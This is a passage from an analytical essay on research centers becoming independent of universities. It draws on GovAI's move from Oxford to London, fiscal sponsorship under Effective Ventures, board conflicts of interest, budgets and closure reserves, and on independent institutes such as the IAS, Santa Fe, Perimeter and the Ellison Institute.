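A center that leaves its university no longer needs a faculty's permission to hire, but it has to take over everything the university did for it. GovAI, FHI's largest team until 2021, has publicly described most stages of its departure.

### Two reasons for leaving Oxford

In 2021 GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, had the opportunity to take a senior job at DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI could remain an Oxford center only if he did. GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly because it expected much lower administrative overhead. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

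Sandberg instead blames the faculty's restrictions. Both explanations may be true. With FHI's hiring and fundraising frozen, GovAI had little prospect of growing at Oxford even if Dafoe had stayed. GovAI also had reason to be tactful in 2021, because several FHI researchers who planned to help it still needed the university's approval, whereas Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed.

Oxford hasn't explained why it refused to let GovAI's director be paid by an AI company, but the refusal would be easy to defend because GovAI studied how governments should regulate such companies. Leaving the university freed GovAI to make this arrangement.

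A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study regulation fairly when Dafoe, its planned co-leader, worked for DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decisions it affected, and that no single sector (industry, academia or policy) would have a majority on its board. In the end, Ben Garfinkel ran GovAI. Dafoe became its president, an advisory role, and also sat on its advisory board until 2024. These were sensible precautions, but GovAI wrote the rules itself and had nobody above it to enforce them.

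### From Oxford to London

GovAI started with a placeholder website and a mailing list while it formed a board and looked for money. In his review of 2021, Garfinkel credits the heads of policy, strategy and operations with most of the work of leaving. Over several months they redesigned the management structure, built a new website and raised $3.8 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to act as fiscal sponsor, so GovAI could employ people before it had its own legal entity. Garfinkel thought the main gain was flexibility in hiring, fundraising and planning new programs.

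When GovAI relaunched, its money no longer went through the faculty's accounts, but it was still in the same building as FHI and GPI, and Garfinkel still held a research post at FHI. In April 2025 it moved to King's Cross in London to be closer to officials and a larger pool of possible recruits.

GovAI grew from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 40, including visitors, by the end of 2025. That is about as many as FHI had at its peak. GovAI's spending almost doubled in a year to $11.9 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

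GovAI has also kept its access to governments without Oxford's name. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. GovAI has lent staff to the British government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and Britain's AI minister spoke at one of its events in November 2025. One of its 2025 reports estimated that if AI helped many more science graduates make dangerous viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report.

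Independence probably doesn't explain all of this growth, because demand for advice on AI rose everywhere. LawAI, another independent institute, grew from 20 to 28 staff in the same year, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). CSET also grew quickly, inside Georgetown University. Still, GovAI's record shows that leaving a famous university need not ruin a center that officials already know.

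### What a center has to build

A founder should expect to set up at least the following before the first salary is due.

- **A legal entity.** GovAI has an American charity that controls a British nonprofit company. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, also set up two bodies when it became independent: a company with its own board, and a charity that takes donations and owns its intellectual property, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). A British center with a few American donors may need only one entity and an American "friends of" charity to pass on their gifts, as Americans for Oxford does for the university.
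- **A board.** Its members are legally responsible for the money and can dismiss the director.
- **Payroll and accounts.** GovAI had its first audit only after it had left its fiscal sponsor.
- **Visa sponsorship.** The center needs its license before foreign researchers can move over from the university.
- **Insurance.** British employers must insure themselves against claims by injured staff. A center will also want cover for its directors, its events and its researchers' travel.
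- **Data protection.** GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, and it has to keep all those people's details safe and delete them when it no longer needs them.
- **Reserves.** The center needs money it can spend on anything, including its own closure.

GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024 to take over work its sponsor had done and to support more recruitment. It added recruiters, an office manager and a personnel team the next year, and hired its own lawyer soon after.

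### A budget for ten people

Suppose a ten-person center has an income of £1 million a year, and each researcher costs £80,000 and each administrator £50,000, including taxes and pensions. At a university, the center pays overhead of 15% on its direct costs and employs nine researchers and one administrator. As a nonprofit, it needs a second administrator, so it can have only eight researchers.

| Cost | University center | Independent nonprofit |
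|---|---|---|
| Researchers | £720,000 | £640,000 |
| Administrators | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| University overhead | £130,000 | None |
| Rent | In overhead | £60,000 |
| Payroll, accounts and audit | In overhead | £30,000 |
| Legal and employment advice | In overhead | £15,000 |
| Insurance | In overhead | £10,000 |
| Computers and data protection | In overhead | £15,000 |
| Visa license and advice | In overhead | £10,000 |
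| Savings for reserves | None | £50,000 |
| Travel, events and computing power | £100,000 | £70,000 |
| **Total** | **£1,000,000** | **£1,000,000** |

The university center gets an extra researcher and £30,000 more for travel, events and computing. The nonprofit ends the year with £50,000 in the bank, but it would still be worse off if those savings counted as research money. The two would spend the same amount on research if the university charged about 32%, or about 23% with the nonprofit's savings included. A founder is therefore unlikely to save money by leaving a host that charges 15%, but probably would by leaving one that charges 40%.

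The nonprofit's costs could be higher than those in the table. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts 10% of that year's spending under facilities and equipment and 13% under contract services, including lawyers. Together that is 23%, while the same items in the table come to 14%. At GovAI's rate, the center would have to give up its whole travel and computing budget and £20,000 of its savings. But GovAI was setting up two new legal entities that year, and some of its contractors may have done work that a university wouldn't have provided.

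The comparison also leaves out delays. If the university takes four months longer to fill a researcher's post, the center loses about £27,000 worth of that person's work, though it keeps the unspent salary if the funder allows it. At FHI, which had millions unspent, the lost work would have outweighed almost any overhead charge.

### Fiscal sponsorship as a halfway step

A center can put off most of these tasks by joining a fiscal sponsor, usually for a fee. A new group can then start work within weeks, but the sponsor's board has the final say, and the center shares a legal entity with the sponsor's other projects.

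GovAI described its sponsorship as temporary, and the arrangement lasted about three years. The sponsoring charity, which changed its name from Centre for Effective Altruism to Effective Ventures, also housed 80,000 Hours, the donors' group Giving What We Can and several other organizations.

After FTX collapsed, the Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. The inquiry's scope included how the trustees had governed the charity and whether its assets were at risk, according to *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2024 the commission found that the trustees had met their legal duties. The charity filed its accounts for the year to June 2022 in October 2023, 159 days late, according to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns* page. Until then, prospective donors to GovAI could not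 check those accounts.

Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that the British and American charities together paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The money came from FTX or from donors who had agreed to fund the settlement, so projects didn't lose gifts that other people had made for their work.

Robinson also announced that every project would have to become independent, probably within one or two years. He said the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralization clearer. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, argued that a careful project and a risky one can't comfortably share a legal entity, because either the careful one is exposed to the risky one's mistakes or the risky one has to be too cautious. He added that part-time volunteer trustees couldn't properly oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive.

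According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), the grant adviser Longview left Effective Ventures in February 2024, Giving What We Can in August and GovAI on 15 November. GovAI says the change didn't disrupt its programs. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the grantmaker EA Funds decided to leave as a single organization, with a target date of 1 July 2025, according to the Centre's *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. Small research centers could also form a single organization and share one board, audit and payroll.

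A sponsor can also stop sponsoring projects for ordinary reasons. Rethink Charity decided to end its sponsorship program in 2022 because others offered services as good for a similar price. It named Effective Ventures' operations team as one of them, but a project that moved there would have had to move again within about two years.

The safest sponsor is probably one that does little besides sponsor projects. Another commenter on Robinson's post argued that the sponsor's board should consist of people with time to supervise projects, rather than the leaders of a movement. Before signing, a center should get the sponsor to promise at least a year's notice before ending the arrangement, and to let the center take its name, unspent grants and staff when it leaves.

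### Boards of friends

A nonprofit's board is supposed to notice when the director is making a mistake. As with peer review in this field, the people qualified to spot such mistakes often know the director well or fund the center.

GovAI tried to widen its choice of board members in 2024. After a long search in which it vetted dozens of candidates, it invited two people it already knew, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ding had written papers with Dafoe and been on GovAI's list of affiliates. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked at FHI and then run CSER. Both are well qualified, and Ó hÉigeartaigh knows better than most people how a center's relationship with its host can break down.

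Another member, Tasha McCauley, was a trustee of Effective Ventures until March 2024 while also serving on GovAI's advisory board. If the two organizations had disagreed about when GovAI should leave or how much money it could take, she would have had a trustee's duties to Effective Ventures but loyalties to both. Similarly, the first independent board of the 80,000 Hours company included an Open Philanthropy employee who had previously worked for 80,000 Hours. Someone like that knows the organization well, but may find it hard to tell the director that a program isn't worth funding, or to tell the funder that it is asking for too much.

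Staff who disagree with their director can be in a weak position too. Two of the three directors of GovAI's British company are GovAI managers, including Anderljung, who leads the research. If a researcher in London accused him of suppressing a paper, he would be both the subject of the complaint and a director of the company handling it. The researcher could complain to the American parent, which controls the company and has no GovAI employees on its board. Not every small nonprofit has a second board, and the free-speech duties of English universities don't apply to any of them.

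A center can reduce this problem with little effort. It can assign complaints to one board member who has never worked with the director, and let staff go to that person without telling their manager. It can also limit board members' terms to, say, six years, and keep current staff of its main funder off the board.

Openness about donors also depends on the board. After GovAI named its funders for 2021, a reader asked about one of them. GovAI removed the name, explaining that the donor had wanted to be anonymous, and described the donor only as a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry. That may well be true, but no outside committee had publicly checked it.

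### Two or three donors

Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totaling about $13 million. The 2024 grants came to $3.5 million, or 58% of GovAI's spending that year, though some of the money may have been for later years. GovAI's other large donors in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. GovAI still listed both funders in 2025. It has said that it relies on relatively few donors and wants more.

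GovAI kept its main funder when it left its university, so it still faces most of the risk of losing that funder's money. A university center that lost its main funder would at least have a host that could choose to pay salaries for a few months.

Reserves help only if the center can spend them. In June 2024, Effective Ventures had net funds of £43.3 million and a policy of holding at least six months' costs in reserve. But its free reserves, the part not already committed or tied up in fixed assets, were negative £1.3 million. It was trying to sell assets worth £16.2 million, probably mostly the conference venue Wytham Abbey.

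### Training people without degrees

GovAI can't award doctorates, so it trains people through three-month fellowships and one-year research posts. Applications for the fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, for about 80 places. They nearly doubled in the year GovAI moved from Oxford to London, so losing the Oxford address evidently didn't deter many people. About 60% of former fellows are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year later. Many of the others go on to graduate study, which still requires a university.

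Researchers who left FHI have gone to both universities and independent nonprofits. Sandberg writes that they built new nonprofits. Toby Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, inside the university that closed FHI, and also sits on GovAI's board. These choices are weak evidence of what researchers prefer, since people can only take jobs they are offered.

### Closing with enough money left

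Effective Ventures, a nonprofit, has shrunk and is closing. It mainly hosted other projects, but its closure is a useful comparison with FHI's because staff at both got the news in late 2023. Effective Ventures' projects had one or two years to find new homes, while FHI's remaining staff had about half a year at most before Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Severance terms for either group don't appear to be public.

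Effective Ventures' staff in Britain fell from 109 to 68 in the year to June 2025, according to the charity database page *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Many of those who left its payroll probably kept their jobs under a new employer. Effective Ventures now expects to wind down "in 2026 or beyond", a year later than it expected in its previous report (*Trustees' Report*, 2025).

The trustees could be this generous because they decided to close while donors were still giving. A center whose only large grant has just ended can't do the same. In the ten-person budget, three months' notice for all staff would cost £185,000, and rent and services for those months another £35,000. The total is £220,000 before any redundancy pay, and the center would need more than four years to save that much at £50,000 a year.

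A founder should therefore ask the first funder for that £220,000 at the start, and the board should agree never to spend it on research. If the center's other money runs out and no new grant has arrived, the board should give notice that day. Many directors will want to wait another month for a promising donor, but the delay will hurt staff if the donor says no.

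## What independent science institutes show about speculative research

Existential-risk centers are too young to show what happens to an independent center over 50 years. A few institutes for mathematics and physics have much longer records, and they also employ people whose work may produce no results for decades.

### Princeton, Santa Fe and Waterloo

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, is the best-known independent science institute. In 1930 Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who had sold their department store, gave $5 million to start it. The money went into an endowment, a fund whose investment returns support an institution. The first director, Abraham Flexner, wanted scholars to follow their curiosity without having to teach, and Albert Einstein was one of his first professors.

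The institute is legally separate from Princeton University but relied on it heavily at first. Its mathematicians worked in the university's mathematics building until 1939, and Flexner hired three of them from the university's staff.

A group of scientists, mostly from Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 1984. They wanted to study complex systems, such as economies and immune systems, in which many simple parts interact. They hoped for a large endowment but had to start with small grants and gifts.

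The Perimeter Institute in Waterloo, Canada, studies theoretical physics, including questions that experiments may not settle for a long time, such as what space and time are made of. Mike Lazaridis, a co-founder of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, set it up in 1999 and gave it C$100 million. The Canadian and Ontario governments later became major funders too.

| Institute | Main sources of money | Permanent research posts | Visitors | Degrees |
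|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | Endowment, with some grants and gifts | About 30 professors | About 200 a year | None |
| Santa Fe Institute | Grants, gifts and company memberships | None; resident researchers have renewable terms | Many, including about 100 external professors with jobs elsewhere | None |
| Perimeter Institute | Government grants and private gifts | Yes, some shared with nearby universities | Many, mostly for short stays | A master's course; the University of Waterloo awards the degree |

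All three institutes still need universities to train their researchers and employ most of their visitors. Santa Fe's external professors keep their university salaries, so the institute can have a large faculty for little more than the price of rooms and flights. An existential-risk center could do the same. A volcanologist with a permanent job in a geology department could spend two months a year at the center, without philosophers having to assess her for a permanent job there.

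### Judging work that has no results yet

The Institute for Advanced Study gives permanent posts to people who have already done outstanding work and then largely leaves them alone. The logician Kurt Gödel published almost nothing after 1958 but remained a professor there until he retired in 1976, although annual reviewers would probably have judged those 18 years a failure.

Santa Fe can't offer lifetime posts, but it has backed researchers whose work journals had rejected. In 1983 the economist Brian Arthur began circulating a paper about how a technology can win a market through early luck and then shut out better rivals. Several journals rejected the paper before one published it in 1989. By then Arthur was running Santa Fe's first economics program.

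Perimeter has to satisfy governments, which usually commit money for about five years at a time and want evidence that the last grant did some good. Since its theories may go untested for decades, that evidence has to come mainly from papers, prizes and the opinions of outside physicists.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who turned down a post at the Institute for Advanced Study, criticized this kind of freedom in his memoirs. He argued that the Institute's scholars had too little to do when they ran out of ideas. With no students to ask awkward questions and no experimenters nearby, they sat in their offices and felt guilty. Feynman loved teaching, and many mathematicians have done well at the Institute, but his objection may also apply to the Future of Humanity Institute, which spared its researchers from teaching.

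Leaving a university also doesn't get rid of quarrels between disciplines, even at a rich institute. In 1973 the institute's director wanted to appoint Robert Bellah, a sociologist of religion, to help start a school of social science. The faculty voted against him by 13 to 8, with every mathematician opposed. The director persisted and the dispute reached the newspapers, but Bellah withdrew after a death in his family. Oxford's philosophers were similarly reluctant to give a scientist a permanent post.

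The institute had a similar problem with engineering. John von Neumann built one of the first modern computers there, and a team under the meteorologist Jule Charney developed computer weather forecasting. Many professors thought building machines didn't belong at an institute for theory. Charney left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956, von Neumann died the next year, and the institute soon gave up computing. A founder who wants an independent center to stay open to new subjects can't leave every appointment to the first group of permanent professors.

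### The Howard Hughes scientists

These stories can't show whether long, flexible funding improves research, because nobody knows what Gödel or Arthur would have done on ordinary grants. Biology offers a better comparison. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports scientists who keep their laboratories and professorships at universities. It funds the person, who can change projects at any time. The first term lasts five years, the first review is fairly forgiving, and anyone whose support ends gets about two years of reduced funding to adjust. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project described in advance. Scientists whose projects fail struggle to renew it.

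Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious awards early in their careers but relied on federal grants. They weighted the second group toward scientists whose records made them look like plausible Hughes candidates, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

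The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything the same scientist had written before the appointment. The subject keywords on their papers changed too, which suggests that they moved into new areas.

The extra flops may mean that the scientists were taking bigger risks, as Azoulay and colleagues conclude, but the figures are only weak evidence for this. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, flops made up about the same share of the papers as before, while the share of big successes rose by about 40%. Some failures would never have become papers, so counting flops may understate how often this freedom led to failure.

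The comparison has other weaknesses. Hughes chose its scientists after careful review and may have spotted promise that didn't show in their publication records. It also gave them a lot of money and a famous award, which would have attracted good students and perhaps extra citations. This study can't show how much of the improvement came from the five-year terms and how much from the money or the prestige.

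Still, the scientists achieved all this without leaving their universities. Founders may therefore be able to get part of what they want from independence through the donor's terms. It also matters who employs the staff. Hughes employs and pays the scientists, while the university provides the laboratory and the title. Oxford employed FHI's staff, so even flexible money couldn't protect them from the freeze.

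Existential-risk centers usually have few permanent professors, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute would have found it much harder to run its program with researchers on two-year contracts. A donor could copy the program by paying established professors to spend five years on extreme risks. That would exclude people like many of the researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, who had unusual backgrounds and no permanent post to return to.

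### The Ellison Institute in Oxford

Oxford also has the Ellison Institute of Technology, a new institute that is independent of the university and on a far larger scale than FHI. Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, pays for it. In December 2024 the University of Oxford (2024) announced an alliance in which the institute would invest at least £130 million. The following October, Ellison agreed to spend a further £890 million on a campus for up to 7,000 employees, according to Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* (2025).

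By then the institute had lost its first president. John Bell, a well-known Oxford medical scientist, left in September 2025 after clashing with Ellison and the chief operating officer over a "downgraded vision" for the project. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reported in November that Ellison had tightened his control and cut between 10 and 20 projects to a handful. The remaining projects were in AI and robotics, DNA sequencing, generative biology (designing and writing DNA) and plant science. Work on pandemic preparedness, the subject closest to existential risk, was among the projects dropped. A former employee complained of "a bait and switch". Ellison had committed £2 billion of the £10 billion he planned to invest over ten years.

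Santa Ono, the second president of the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, lasted about a year. In August 2026 the institute replaced him with a three-person board (Ellison Institute of Technology, *EIT Names Board of Directors*, 2026), and he moved to another of Ellison's institutes, in Los Angeles. All three board members already held senior jobs at the Oxford institute, so none is an outsider who could easily oppose Ellison, the donor.

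But the Ellison Institute of Technology is still hiring. In autumn 2026 it named two people to lead its AI and robotics work, recruited research group leaders in generative biology and welcomed a second group of scholars to Oxford. In late November it presented a new plant biology team. People working in subjects Larry Ellison still likes may have excellent jobs, with more money than any existential-risk center could offer.

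The university has also done fairly well. Cherwell reported that the university still received £20 million a year from the institute, on top of £30 million for scholarships, and could take stakes in companies from joint research. In September 2025 it had also received £118 million for a vaccine research program. The institute's staff had much less protection when Ellison changed his plans.

Lazaridis had a lot of influence at Perimeter too, and chaired its board for many years. But he made his largest gifts before BlackBerry's sales collapsed, and the governments that also funded Perimeter had their own reasons to keep it going. A founder promised £10 million over ten years should ask how much the donor will pay now, because the rest depends on the donor's fortune and continued interest.

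### Organizations with a closing date

Some newer institutes are meant to be temporary. A focused research organization is a nonprofit that builds one tool or dataset for other scientists, then closes or turns into something else. Each has 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million in funding, and three to seven years to do its work, according to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025). Marblestone and Gamick run Convergent Research, the nonprofit that has launched most of these organizations.

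The first results are good, by their account. One organization set out to make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in single cells, and increased the number of samples scientists can analyze at once about 27-fold. Another released the largest public dataset on how approved drugs interact with human receptors. A third develops Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which helped Google DeepMind's AI reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Others are at an earlier stage, including one that plans a telescope to map very faint matter and had only tested a prototype.

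Marblestone and colleagues first set exact targets years ahead, but research proved too unpredictable for that. They now fix the overall aim and revise the short-term goals several times a year. Some founders struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing team, and those who ran short of money halfway through had particular trouble raising more. Convergent now tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start.

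The fixed lifespan has hardly been tested. Only a few of the organizations had become new nonprofits by December 2025, when Marblestone and his co-inventor Sam Rodriques gave an interview for FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. Rodriques called the model "still an experiment". He also thought five years was only a guideline, and that founders should take three or seven if their project needed it. That flexibility is sensible, but a director who can choose the closing date may keep finding reasons to move it. Most of the evidence so far comes from people who promote the model. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) describes a new study of it, though Convergent's British arm is a partner in the study.

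Funders are already supporting independent science institutes, though the question is not settled. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced up to $1 billion for independent research organizations, including this kind. In Britain, Convergent Research worked with the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a government funder of ambitious science, to choose five teams from nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency. One idea the teams explored was building rules for AI into computer hardware. Convergent and the agency have since launched two British organizations, Meridial and Echo Labs.

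Most existential-risk research wouldn't qualify. Marblestone tells applicants not to propose merely to "investigate a question", and asks what they will build. GPI could hardly have answered that for its work on what people owe future generations. A team that wanted to build reliable tests for AI agents, or a cheap sensor for unfamiliar viruses, would have a much better chance.

### What existential-risk centers can copy

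Even a center that builds nothing could adopt a planned closing date. FHI started with three years of funding and then continued from grant to grant. A center with five years of funding could offer every researcher a contract to the end date and set aside part of the last year for finishing papers and finding jobs. If a new donor appeared in the fourth year, the board could start another five-year term. Otherwise, the center would close when its staff expected it to.

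An endowment is harder to copy. An institution that wants its endowment to last can usually spend about 4% of it a year, so the ten-person center in the earlier budget, which costs £1 million a year, would need £25 million. If FHI had received its whole £13.3 million gift in 2018 and been free to invest it, it could have spent about £530,000 a year indefinitely, enough for roughly five people. Donors who think the worst dangers from AI will arrive within ten years have little reason to pay for research decades from now, though an endowment might suit those who care more about philosophical questions that take a long time to answer.

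Existential-risk centers can't safely copy the light supervision at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Flexner could hire Einstein there because physicists already agreed that he was extraordinary, and mathematicians anywhere can check a colleague's proof. People who study extreme risks agree much less about which of them do good work. A center that gave 30 of them jobs for life might be stuck with its early hiring mistakes for decades.

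The famous institutes also make independence look safer than it is, because people tend to forget the ones that closed. The Basel Institute for Immunology opened in Switzerland in 1971. The drug company Roche funded it entirely and let its scientists, most of them on renewable contracts, choose their own research. Three of the institute's scientists won Nobel Prizes. In 2000 Roche decided to turn it into a center for medical genomics, and the scientists had no other funder to keep the original institute open.
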